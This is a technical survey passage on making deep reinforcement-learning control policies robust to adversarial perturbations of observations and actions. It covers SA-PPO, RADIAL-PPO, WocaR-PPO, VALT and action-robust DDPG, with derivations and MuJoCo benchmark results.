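Zhang and colleagues call their model of this problem the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It is an ordinary MDP plus the set $B(s)$ of false states that the adversary may show in place of $s$. At each step the adversary picks $\hat s$ from $B(s)$ and the policy draws its action from $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$. The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state $s$. The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

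$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\hat s)}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\tilde V(s')\big]$$

The right-hand side defines a contraction, for much the same reason that OA-PI's operator is one, so evaluating a fixed policy is in principle no harder than before.

Improving the policy is harder, because an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every starting state. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, with a discount of 0.99, always choosing action 1 has worst-case values of 0, 100 and 100 in states 1, 2 and 3, while acting at random has a value of 50 in each. A policy can earn 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it always chooses action 1 in both. It must then always choose action 1 in state 1 too, because the adversary can show it state 1 when it is really in state 2 or 3. Its value from state 1 is therefore 0, which is worse than acting at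 random. OA-PI could improve its policy one state at a time, but in an SA-MDP, changing the response to one observation affects every true state in which the adversary can show that observation.

### The SA-PPO penalty

Since an optimal policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues try to limit the damage instead. They prove that

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big] \;\le\; C\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big), \qquad C = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

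The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of actions. If perturbed observations never change the action distribution, the distance is zero and the adversary can do no harm.

The theorem gives a very weak guarantee. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is about 20,000 times the largest reward, but two values can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The bound is informative only if no false reading changes any probability by more than about 0.01, so the theorem's main use is to motivate a penalty on the distance.

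For Gaussian policies, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to compute, and it limits the total variation distance through $D_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. Take one torque, with mean $m$ at the true state, mean $\hat m$ at the false one, and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ at both. The normalizing constants cancel, which leaves

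$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal N(m,\sigma^2)}\left[\frac{(a-\hat m)^2-(a-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{\sigma^2+(m-\hat m)^2-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{(m-\hat m)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the mean torque shifts by 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the KL divergence is $0.01/0.08 = 0.125$. This bounds the total variation distance at 0.25 (its actual value is 0.20). The KL divergence adds up across torques, so a shift of 0.1 on all six of Walker2d's joints gives a KL divergence of 0.75.

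SA-PPO subtracts the largest such divergence from PPO's clipped objective $L(\theta)$:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) - \beta\sum_t \max_{\hat s\in B(s_t)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

The rollouts, the critic and the advantages are the same as in PPO, and no adversary acts while the algorithm collects data. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ from six values between 0.003 and 1, and raised $\epsilon$ gradually from zero over the first three quarters of training.

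An actor could lower its penalty by acting more randomly while its mean stayed just as sensitive. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.4, for example, cuts the penalty for the same shift from 0.125 to 0.031. In their derivation, Zhang and colleagues treat the penalty as a function of the mean's weights alone, which prevents this if the code does the same.

### Finding the worst nearby reading

Computing the penalty requires finding the false state with the largest divergence. Plain gradient search gets stuck if it starts from the true state, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient is therefore also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each gradient step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Their PPO version takes ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$. Like PGD, the search can miss the worst case and make the policy look steadier than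 it is.

Certified output bounds, by contrast, can overestimate how much the output can change. They are computed by passing the whole range of allowed readings through the network, layer by layer, to get limits that no output can exceed. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, tracks a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Suppose a reading lies between −0.1 and 0.1, two neurons each compute the reading plus 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it uses only each neuron's limits, 0.9 and 1.1, and ignores that the neurons move together. Zhang and colleagues combine intervals with a tighter method that takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Minimizing an upper limit forces the true maximum below it, but the actor may end up less responsive than it needs to be.

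Certified training also guarantees a limit on how much perturbed observations can change the agent's actions. On Walker2d, the certified limit on the change in any torque averaged 0.13 for the deterministic version of the method and 1.57 for its undefended counterpart, out of a possible 2. This guarantee does not extend to return. SA-PPO's certified divergence on Walker2d averaged 0.098, and with that value, the theorem above still allows a loss of over 4,000 times the largest reward.

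### Four attacks

To test the policies, Zhang and colleagues used these attacks on observations, two of them new:

- Random adds uniform noise within the allowed range.
- Critic looks for the false state whose induced action has the lowest value in the true state, by following the gradient of $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$ with respect to $\hat s$. PPO has no Q-function, so against PPO the attack minimizes $V(\hat s)$.
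- Maximal action difference (MAD) looks for the false state that changes the policy's output most, whether or not the new action is harmful.
- Robust Sarsa (RS) first trains a new Q-function for the finished policy, and then uses it as Critic does.

The PPO version of the Critic attack finds a reading that looks like a bad situation, such as a robot about to fall. This is a poor attack because the policy's response to that reading may not harm a robot that is standing upright.

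The "robust" in Robust Sarsa describes the attacker's critic. A critic with jagged estimates gives misleading gradients, so the training loss also penalizes differences between nearby actions:

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \eta\sum_i\max_{\hat a\text{ near }a_i}\big[Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

Including the second sum made the attack much stronger on Walker2d, lowering standard PPO's score under attack from 2,225 to 914. On Humanoid, a simulated person, the attack was stronger without the second sum.

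The table gives the original results for PPO and for SA-PPO trained with SGLD. Training took two million steps on Hopper and Walker2d and ten million on Humanoid. The strength $\epsilon$ was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the others. These values are in normalized units, so 0.05 is about a twentieth of a sensor's usual spread. Each column describes one trained agent over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, SA-PPO | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, SA-PPO | Humanoid, PPO | Humanoid, SA-PPO |
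|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 3,523 | 4,620 | 4,912 | 5,271 | 6,624 |
| Random | 2,915 | 3,080 | 4,480 | 4,895 | 5,648 | 6,614 |
| Critic | 1,799 | 3,666 | 4,589 | 5,019 | 5,495 | 6,587 |
| MAD | 1,505 | 2,997 | 4,469 | 4,756 | 1,140 | 6,586 |
| RS | 779 | 1,403 | 914 | 2,606 | 1,036 | 6,201 |
| RS and MAD combined | 734 | 1,415 | 927 | 2,468 | 884 | 6,074 |

Under the strongest of these attacks, SA-PPO keeps 92% of its nominal return on Humanoid, 50% on Walker2d and 40% on Hopper. Each figure comes from a single agent, which is weak evidence on its own, but Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 agents of each kind, and the medians and quartiles under attack improved on all three robots.

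They also tried training PPO directly under the Critic attack, but this failed completely. With half the training steps under attack, the nominal return was 174 on Hopper and −11 on Walker2d. Since the Critic attack is poorly suited to PPO, this result doesn't show that training PPO under a better one would fail.

MAD searches for the same perturbed observation that SA-PPO's penalty trains the policy to resist, so it tests whether the training achieved its aim, not whether the policy is safe. On Walker2d, MAD reduces standard PPO's return by 3%, while RS reduces it by 80%.

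The Q-function in RS, like the one in Min-Q, assumes that no attack follows the current step. Later attacks such as SA-RL and PA-AD can plan ahead because they train a second policy to choose the false readings. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO trained with the same penalty had a return on Walker2d of 4,323 without an attack, 4,097 under RS and 281 under a learned attack. The 2020 scores are therefore only upper limits on the worst-case return.

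### From DDPG to TD3

A deterministic policy has no spread, so the total variation distance between any two different actions is already at its maximum. Zhang and colleagues get around this by imagining a little Gaussian noise on each action. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to the change in the action, and their SA-DDPG penalizes

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\|_2$$

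For each version, the table reports the agent with the median return under its strongest attack, out of 11 training runs. It lists the nominal return first and the return under that attack second.

| Robot | DDPG | SA-DDPG, SGLD | SA-DDPG, certified bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
| Walker2d | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

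Returns under attack improve everywhere. The nominal gain on Walker2d is less convincing. DDPG's score of 1,870 is less than half of what TD3 usually reaches there, so the penalty may mostly have stabilised a base algorithm that trains badly.

There appears to be no published version of this penalty for TD3. For SAC, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, found no released code and had to write their own. Putting the penalty into TD3 would change only the actor's objective:

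$$\max_\mu\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[Q_1(s,\mu(s)) - \beta\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\|_2\Big]$$

The twin critics, their target and the replay buffer would stay the same, so the critics would still estimate nominal return. The penalty should take less computation than OA-TD3's two searches through a critic, because the search for $\hat s$ uses only the actor's gradients and TD3 updates its actor every second round. The target actor would also become steadier, after a delay.

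The penalty might complement TD3's smoothing noise, since it would keep the action induced by a perturbed observation within the range the critic averages over. This is speculative, though, because standard TD3 was fragile to action attacks even within that range.

A value of $\beta$ that suits one robot may not suit another, because the penalty is measured in torque and $Q_1$ in discounted return. That return is roughly 1,000 for a robot that receives a reward of 10 per step and 300 for one that receives 3, so the same $\beta$ would weigh about three times as heavily on the second robot. Dividing $Q_1$ by its average magnitude over the batch would largely fix this. The schedule would also need to change, because a standard TD3 run lasts a million steps, and Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DDPG for that long before adding the penalty. They then raised $\epsilon$ over the next half million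 steps and held it for another half million.

### RADIAL-PPO

SA-PPO penalizes every shift in the policy's output equally, even if the new action is just as good. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use the advantage to distinguish harmful shifts. Their method, RADIAL-PPO, uses certified bounds to find the range of means that false readings can produce. It then computes PPO's clipped objective a second time, with the worst probability ratio that this range allows:

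$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\hat\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(\hat\rho_t,1-\kappa,1+\kappa)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat\rho_t$ is the lowest possible ratio if the advantage is positive and the highest if it is negative. The actor maximizes a weighted average of $L_{\text{adv}}$ and the ordinary objective.

Suppose the recorded torque was 0.5, the policy's mean is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and false readings can move the mean anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The torque is 0.54 times as likely as under the old policy if the mean is 0.2, and 1.45 times as likely if it is 0.4. If the torque had a positive advantage, the loss uses 0.54, and the actor can improve the loss by moving its mean towards 0.5. If the advantage was negative, the loss uses 1.45, and the actor can improve the loss by moving its mean away from 0.5. In either case, the actor can also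 improve the loss by narrowing the range of means that false readings can produce.

The new term also loosens PPO's limit on policy changes. If the mean moves to 0.4 and the range becomes 0.3 to 0.5, the real ratio is 1.46. This is above the limit of 1.2, so the ordinary objective has zero gradient. But the worst-case ratio is only 1.0, so $L_{\text{adv}}$ still moves the policy in the same direction.

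Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO for about 4.1 million steps each, using the code of Zhang and colleagues for the comparison. These are the returns without an attack and under MAD at the training strength:

| Robot and $\epsilon$ | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0.075 | 3,635 / 1,283 | 3,776 / 3,264 | 5,252 / 4,475 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 2,741 / 1,524 | 3,585 / 3,165 | 3,738 / 3,252 |
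| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 5,566 / 1,483 | 4,175 / 4,173 | 4,724 / 4,009 |

RADIAL-PPO clearly leads on Walker2d and is about level with SA-PPO on Hopper, but its nominal return on HalfCheetah is 15% lower than PPO's. However, the comparison used only the MAD attack on these robots, and MAD can miss most of a policy's weakness. Its results also vary erratically between trained policies. For example, standard PPO's return on Walker2d fell to 1,968 in this comparison at an attack strength of 0.0375, while the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained still scored 4,469 at 0.05.

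### WocaR-PPO

SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO treat each decision separately, but an agent whose actions change little under perturbation can still be in a dangerous state. Nakanishi and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. In fog the wide bridge is the better choice, however steady the traveller's steps are. Learning to prefer the safer route requires estimating how much an attack would reduce the total reward over many steps.

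WocaR-PPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, gets this information from a worst-case critic, three years before OA-PPO. Its operator is

$$(\mathcal T Q_{\text{adv}})(s,a) = R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a')\Big], \qquad A_{\text{adv}}(s') = \{\pi(\hat s):\hat s\in B(s')\}$$

The set $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that some allowed false reading can induce, where $\pi$ is the deterministic policy used after training. The actions this adversary can induce depend on the policy, whereas OA-PI's adversary can always shift each torque by $\epsilon$. If the policy ignored its sensors, the set would contain a single action. Training can therefore raise the worst-case value by making the policy's actions safer or by shrinking the set, the two remedies in the motor example.

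The exact set is hard to compute, so Liang and colleagues use certified bounds to get lower and upper limits for each torque, then run 50 gradient steps to find the lowest critic estimate within those limits. The resulting box is larger than the true set because the bounds are loose and the box includes combinations of torques that no single false reading could produce. The estimated worst-case value therefore tends to be too low. In training on Walker2d and Ant, the estimates followed the same trend as the measured returns under a learned attack, although reward scaling prevented a direct comparison of their sizes.

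The actor's loss has three parts: PPO's usual loss, a term that favors actions with a high worst-case value, and SA-PPO's penalty with a separate weight for each state. The weight is

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

The penalty on reacting to false readings is weighted by the difference in $Q$ between the best and worst actions. If these are worth 200 and 195, the weight is 5. If the robot is about to fall and they are worth 200 and 50, the weight is 150, so the penalty is 30 times as strong. This makes the penalty strongest where a bad action would lose the most reward, but it may also make the policy sluggish just where it needs to react quickly. In continuous control, both extremes of $Q$ can also come from actions that the robot has never tried. In an ablation on HalfCheetah, the weight improved returns under attack, mostly under learned attacks.

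Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-PPO's return on Walker2d under the strongest attack was 20% higher than that of PA-ATLA-PPO, which trains against a learned adversary. WocaR-PPO also needed only about half the training steps and half the time. It learned to walk with its body lowered, while PA-ATLA-PPO hopped on one leg. Crouching is a plausible general defence against faulty sensor readings, whereas hopping may be a response to one particular attacker.

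### Carrying the idea to off-policy learners

Most of these methods use PPO, but for different reasons. SA-PPO's penalty doesn't require fresh data, as SA-DDPG shows, and Liang and colleagues point out that their critic can learn from old transitions. Old data is a problem for adversaries that learn from experience, as in ATLA, which trains the agent and an adversary in turn. For example, the buffer might record that the robot stood upright, the adversary showed it a lean of three degrees, and the robot fell. The fall depended on how the policy responded to the false lean. Once the policy has changed, the same reading may cause a different action, so the adversary may learn from a result that its perturbation no longer produces.

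As with OA-PI, a record of the executed action does not go out of date in this way. If the critic gives $Q(s,a)$ under attack, the value to the adversary of showing $\hat s$ is $-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\hat s)}[Q(s,a)]$, computed with the current policy. Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) prove that the adversary's optimal value function is the negative of the agent's worst-case value. The adversary therefore needs neither a critic nor environment steps of its own.

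WocaR already uses this principle, and in 2024 Nakanishi and colleagues tried it off-policy, with SAC. It worked on simple pendulum tasks, but on the four standard robots the worst-case estimates dropped too low as $\epsilon$ grew, and the policy suddenly got worse. Tighter certified bounds did not fix this.

Their alternative is a soft-constrained adversary. It starts from a prior $p(\hat s\mid s)$, a distribution of sensor errors that one expects anyway, and pays a price for departing from it:

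$$\nu^* = \arg\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim\nu}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tau\,D(\nu\,\|\,p)$$

When $D$ is the KL divergence, the solution is $\nu^*(\hat s\mid s)\propto p(\hat s\mid s)\exp(-\bar Q(\hat s)/\tau)$, where $\bar Q(\hat s)$ is the expected value of the action that $\hat s$ induces. Harmful readings become more frequent than under the prior $p$, but readings that have zero probability under $p$ still never occur. The critic's target uses the value $-\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim p}[\exp(-\bar Q(\hat s)/\tau)]$.

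Suppose three readings are equally likely under the prior and lead to values of 10, 8 and 4. With $\tau = 4$, the adversary shows them with probabilities of 14%, 23% and 63%, and the target uses a value of 6.5. A very large $\tau$ gives the plain average, 7.3, and a $\tau$ near zero gives the minimum, 4.

The 2024 paper has two algorithms built on SAC, called SofA-SAC and EpsA-SAC. SofA-SAC uses Gaussian sensor noise as the prior, draws 64 readings from it and weights them as above, with $\tau = 4$ by the end of training. On HalfCheetah, raising $\tau$ to 2,048, which is close to training with random noise, gave a higher nominal return but less protection against strong attacks. With some probability, EpsA-SAC uses the worst reading that a gradient search can find, and otherwise it uses a uniformly random one. The probability rises during training from 0 to 0.8 or 1, depending on the robot.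 At 1 the adversary is no longer soft, so softness can't fully explain why EpsA-SAC trains stably and WocaR with SAC does not. Searching over actual readings, which avoids the impossible torque combinations in WocaR's box, may matter as much.

The adversary has to act in both the critic's and the actor's updates. When Nakanishi and colleagues left it out of EpsA-SAC's critic update, the policies were less robust and varied more between runs. Leaving it out of the actor's update lowered performance.

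The 2025 paper renames the approach VALT. VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce the soft adversary's readings, while VALT-EPS keeps the gradient search. Nakanishi and colleagues compared both with earlier defences by testing the median agent of each kind over 20 episodes. The table gives each agent's nominal return, then its lowest average return across a set of attacks, four of them learned.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
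|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
| PPO with SA penalty | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with SA penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
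| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

The SAC methods trained for 0.5 to 3 million steps, WocaR-PPO for 2 to 10 million, and the other PPO methods for 5 to 10 million. WocaR-PPO's worst-case critic helps a lot on Walker2d. The plain penalty does better on HalfCheetah, where it trained for more steps than WocaR-PPO, and on Ant, where both trained for the same number.

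VALT includes the SA penalty on every robot except Walker2d, so the rows for HalfCheetah and Ant show what the adversary adds to the penalty. On HalfCheetah, the adversary raises the worst score from 2,026 to 3,584 or 4,647. The penalty alone already lowers SAC's nominal return by over 40%, and adding the adversary lowers it only a little further. The adversary also helps on Ant, though scores vary by more than 1,000 points between episodes. On Walker2d, where the penalty and the adversary appear separately, the penalty alone has the highest worst score. On Hopper, standard SAC loses only 7% of its return under the strongest attack, so there is little for any defence to improve.

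In off-policy training, a buffer of clean episodes may still lack the states that a robot visits under attack. Nakanishi and colleagues therefore add uniform noise to the observations during part of the data collection. They found that an even mix of clean and noisy observations generally worked well. On Ant, collecting all the data with noise made VALT-SOFT so pessimistic that training failed.

The 2025 paper notes that its argument does not depend on SAC's bonus for random behavior, so it should carry over to TD3. With $K$ false readings $\hat s'_k$ drawn from the prior around the next state, the target would become

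$$y = r-\gamma\tau\log\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\exp\big(-\min_{i=1,2}Q_i'(s',\,\mu'(\hat s'_k)+n)/\tau\big)\Big]$$

and the actor would maximize $Q_1(s,\mu(\hat s))$ over readings drawn from the soft adversary. Neither paper tests a TD3 version.

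## Training against a learned adversary

OA-PI and EpsA-SAC use a critic to search for each perturbation. An older approach gives the adversary its own policy network and trains it by reinforcement learning alongside the agent. Depending on the method, this adversary alters the agent's actions, alters its observations or pushes on the robot's body.

### Taking turns

Alternating training holds one policy fixed while the other learns, then swaps them. During its turn, the adversary faces the ordinary MDP described earlier, with the reward negated. For action attacks, Nie and colleagues write its reward and transition law as

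$$R_\nu(s,\delta) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}\big[R(s,a+\delta)\big], \qquad P_\nu(s'\mid s,\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,a+\delta)\big]$$

When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary's reward and the distribution of the next state depend only on the current state and the adversary's push. The adversary's problem is then an ordinary MDP, so PPO or TD3 can search for the best attack. The agent's problem is also an ordinary MDP when the adversary's policy is fixed.

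Solving the maximin problem exactly would require training a new adversary to convergence after every change to the policy. PPO changes its policy about 977 times in two million steps, so if each adversary needed one million steps of training, the run would take nearly a billion. In practice, the adversary therefore trains only briefly before the agent's next turn. If their turns are equally long, the agent gets one million steps of a two-million-step run. Off-policy methods can avoid dividing the steps this way when the adversary alters actions, because both players can learn from the same stored transition if it contains the action that the motors executed.

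Short turns also mean that each player learns to beat the opponent it has just met, so the two can cycle through the same strategies without settling. In the example of the motor with the circuit breaker, suppose the agent chooses a constant setting and the adversary a constant push of up to 0.2 in either direction, both in steps of 0.01. If the adversary subtracts 0.2, the agent's best reply is full power, which executes as 0.8. The adversary's best reply to full power is to subtract only 0.1, since the motor then executes 0.9 and trips the breaker. The agent moves to 0.99, the adversary subtracts 0.09, and so on until the agent reaches 0.69, which no allowed push can raise to 0.9. The adversary then returns to subtracting 0.2, the agent returns to full power, and the cycle repeats.

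Only one of the 32 settings in this cycle, 0.69, is safe, with a worst-case value of 4.9. The other 31 each have a worst-case value of 0.9. Yet the agent's training curve would look excellent throughout, because at the end of each of its turns it earns 8 or more against the adversary it trained with. Networks that take small gradient steps don't jump between best replies like this, but they can still cycle.

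### Replacing the action or blending into it

Tessler and colleagues define two action-robust processes in which an adversary $\nu$ shares control with the agent's policy $\mu$. In the probabilistic form (PR-MDP), the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In the noisy form (NR-MDP), the executed action is a weighted average of the two, $(1-\alpha)\mu(s)+\alpha\nu(s)$. Tessler and colleagues compare PR-MDP to sudden shoves and NR-MDP to a constant interfering force, such as the extra weight of an unexpectedly heavy robot.

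PR-MDP has much simpler mathematics. The agent's action has no effect on the steps that the adversary takes over, so the optimal value splits into two separate problems:

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big] + \alpha\min_a\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big]$$

The order of moves therefore doesn't matter, and some deterministic policy is optimal. Tessler and colleagues also prove that alternating training converges here if the agent finds its exact best reply each turn. If the adversary's policy moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best reply, each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 0.99 for a full move ($\eta = 1$) and 0.999 for $\eta = 0.1$. The convergence guarantee does not cover NR-MDP, where the best policy may have to be random.

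The table uses the motor example to show what an agent learns from training against each adversary. It lists the best constant setting against a PR or NR adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$, and against the additive adversary of OA-PI.

| Adversary | Best setting | Value against that adversary | Value against additive pushes of up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-MDP, $\alpha = 0.1$ | just under 0.90 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
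| NR-MDP, $\alpha = 0.1$ | just under 0.89 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Additive, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | just under 0.70 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The PR-MDP agent runs the motor up to the breaker's threshold. A safety margin would not help it, because the adversary never adds to its action. Training on PR-MDP can only teach a robot to stay in states where one bad action does limited harm, for example by walking with its body low. The NR-MDP agent leaves only a tiny margin. If it chooses 0.88, blending can lower the executed action to 0.792 but raise it only to 0.892, because the adversary's action cannot exceed 1. Near the limits of the action range, NR-MDP therefore prepares a policy for weak motors much better than for strong ones.

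In practice, Tessler and colleagues train the agent and the adversary as two deterministic actors with one critic, in an algorithm called action-robust DDPG. The critic learns the value of the two policies together. Its targets are

$$y_{\text{PR}} = r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q'(s',\mu'(s'))+\alpha\,Q'(s',\nu'(s'))\big], \qquad y_{\text{NR}} = r+\gamma\,Q'\big(s',(1-\alpha)\mu'(s')+\alpha\nu'(s')\big)$$

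The actor follows the deterministic policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s)\Big],$$

with the critic's slope taken at $a = \mu(s)$ for PR-MDP and at the blended action for NR-MDP. The adversary moves down the matching gradient, with $\alpha$ in place of $1-\alpha$. The agent takes several gradient steps for each one by the adversary, and both draw on the same replay buffer.

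A TD3 version would need some care with the twin critics. Taking the lower of their two estimates stops the agent from favoring overestimated actions, but the adversary seeks low estimates, so it would tend to favor actions that a critic underestimates. A separate, less pessimistic critic for the adversary might help.

Tessler and colleagues tuned the settings on Hopper, with five seeds per configuration, and used the same settings on the other MuJoCo tasks. They chose $\alpha = 0.1$ for both forms, with ten agent updates per adversary update for PR-MDP and one for NR-MDP. In most tasks both forms beat ordinary DDPG, with and without perturbations. The perturbations were random actions and changed masses, so the results are little evidence of how either form performs against a trained attacker.

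In one experiment, the agent acted alone during data collection but still trained against the adversary in the updates. NR-MDP kept its gains, which suggests that they came from the altered objective and not from disturbed exploration. PR-MDP needed the adversary to act during data collection as well to achieve its gains.

### The rerun beside TD3

Nie and colleagues trained both forms as baselines for OA-TD3. Their NR/PR-MDP row gives the higher of the two methods' scores for each task and test, shown here with its stated error:

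| Task | Nominal, TD3 | Nominal, NR/PR-MDP | Min-Q, TD3 | Min-Q, NR/PR-MDP | Min-OA-Q, TD3 | Min-OA-Q, NR/PR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 705 ± 165 | 3,435 | 184 ± 106 | 719 | 56 ± 179 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 1,461 ± 231 | 5,984 | 1,323 ± 402 | 2,941 | 676 ± 348 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 2,616 ± 533 | 1,938 | 2,389 ± 313 | 740 | 1,070 ± 229 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 2,865 ± 92 | 1,110 | 2,381 ± 147 | 621 | 806 ± 170 |

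On Ant and HalfCheetah, both methods lost at least 85% of TD3's nominal return. On Hopper, the better one lost 9% and more than doubled TD3's return under Min-Q, a lead of 5.5 combined standard errors. Its Min-Q return there was about the same as OA-TD3's, which was 2,554 ± 342. On HalfCheetah, the adversary-trained score under Min-Q is 91% of the nominal score, but the two scores may come from different methods, so the ratio may not describe any single policy.

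The setup Nie and colleagues used can't support their conclusion that the low scores reflect a general weakness of training alongside an attacker. They used the settings that Tessler and colleagues recommended after tuning on Hopper alone, and the rerun did best on Hopper. Tessler and colleagues had warned that good settings might not transfer between tasks, and that small changes to them can radically alter NR-MDP's performance. By contrast, OA-TD3's $\epsilon$ and $\omega$ were tuned for each task.

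Nie and colleagues also don't name the base algorithm in the appendix. If they kept the original DDPG, the comparison with TD3 mixes the effect of the adversary with the difference between the two base algorithms. That difference can be large. The ordinary DDPG agent that Zhang and colleagues reported for Ant scored only 1,487 without an attack. A DDPG row in the table would have separated the two effects.

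The attacks were also stronger than most of those the NR-MDP agent had trained against. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and torques between −1 and 1, its adversary can shift a torque of zero by at most 0.1. It can shift a torque by 0.2 only when the agent chooses full torque, and then only towards zero. The test attacks could shift any torque in either direction, by up to 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other robots. This might explain weak results under attack, but not the collapse in nominal return.

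In the original paper, Tessler and colleagues plot returns as curves against a DDPG baseline and give no table of scores, so the rerun's numbers can't be checked directly. They do report one clear failure on InvertedPendulum, a task where a cart balances a pole. PR-MDP did worse there than ordinary DDPG, and they suggest unsuitable settings or an overly strong adversary as the cause.

*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) provides the missing comparison on a version of that task, running both forms beside ordinary DDPG with the same networks and optimizer settings, again at $\alpha = 0.1$. Without any disturbance, the average cost was 0.61 for DDPG, 4.24 for PR-MDP and 8.17 for NR-MDP. So the adversary itself can damage nominal performance, at least on a pendulum and without retuning. It is still unknown how much of the collapse on Ant and HalfCheetah has the same cause.

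### Adversaries that alter observations

Zhang, Chen, Boning and Hsieh, who had all worked on SA-PPO, extended alternating training to false observations in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). They call the method ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries. With PPO for both players, a round goes like this:

1. The agent's policy stays fixed. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and outputs a false one, $\hat s$, within the allowed set $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\hat s$, the adversary receives the negated reward, and PPO updates the adversary.
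2. The adversary stays fixed and keeps attacking. PPO updates the agent on the false states it saw, the actions it took and the rewards that followed.

On its turn, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, as with action attacks, but the agent does not, because the same reading can come from different true states. A policy with memory could use earlier readings to narrow down the true state.

In an attack called SA-RL, an attacker uses the first step alone, against a policy that has finished training. Since the policy no longer changes, the attacker needs to train only once and can take as many steps as its compute budget allows. But a badly trained attacker still makes a fragile policy look robust.

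SA-RL becomes harder to train as the number of sensors grows, because the adversary must choose a perturbation for each one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), an attack that splits this job in two. A learned director picks the direction in which to push the agent's action. The actor, a gradient search, then looks for an allowed false reading that moves the action that way. On Walker2D the director outputs six numbers, one per torque, while an SA-RL adversary outputs 17. The search needs access to the agent's network, so PA-AD is better suited to a developer testing a policy than to an outsider.

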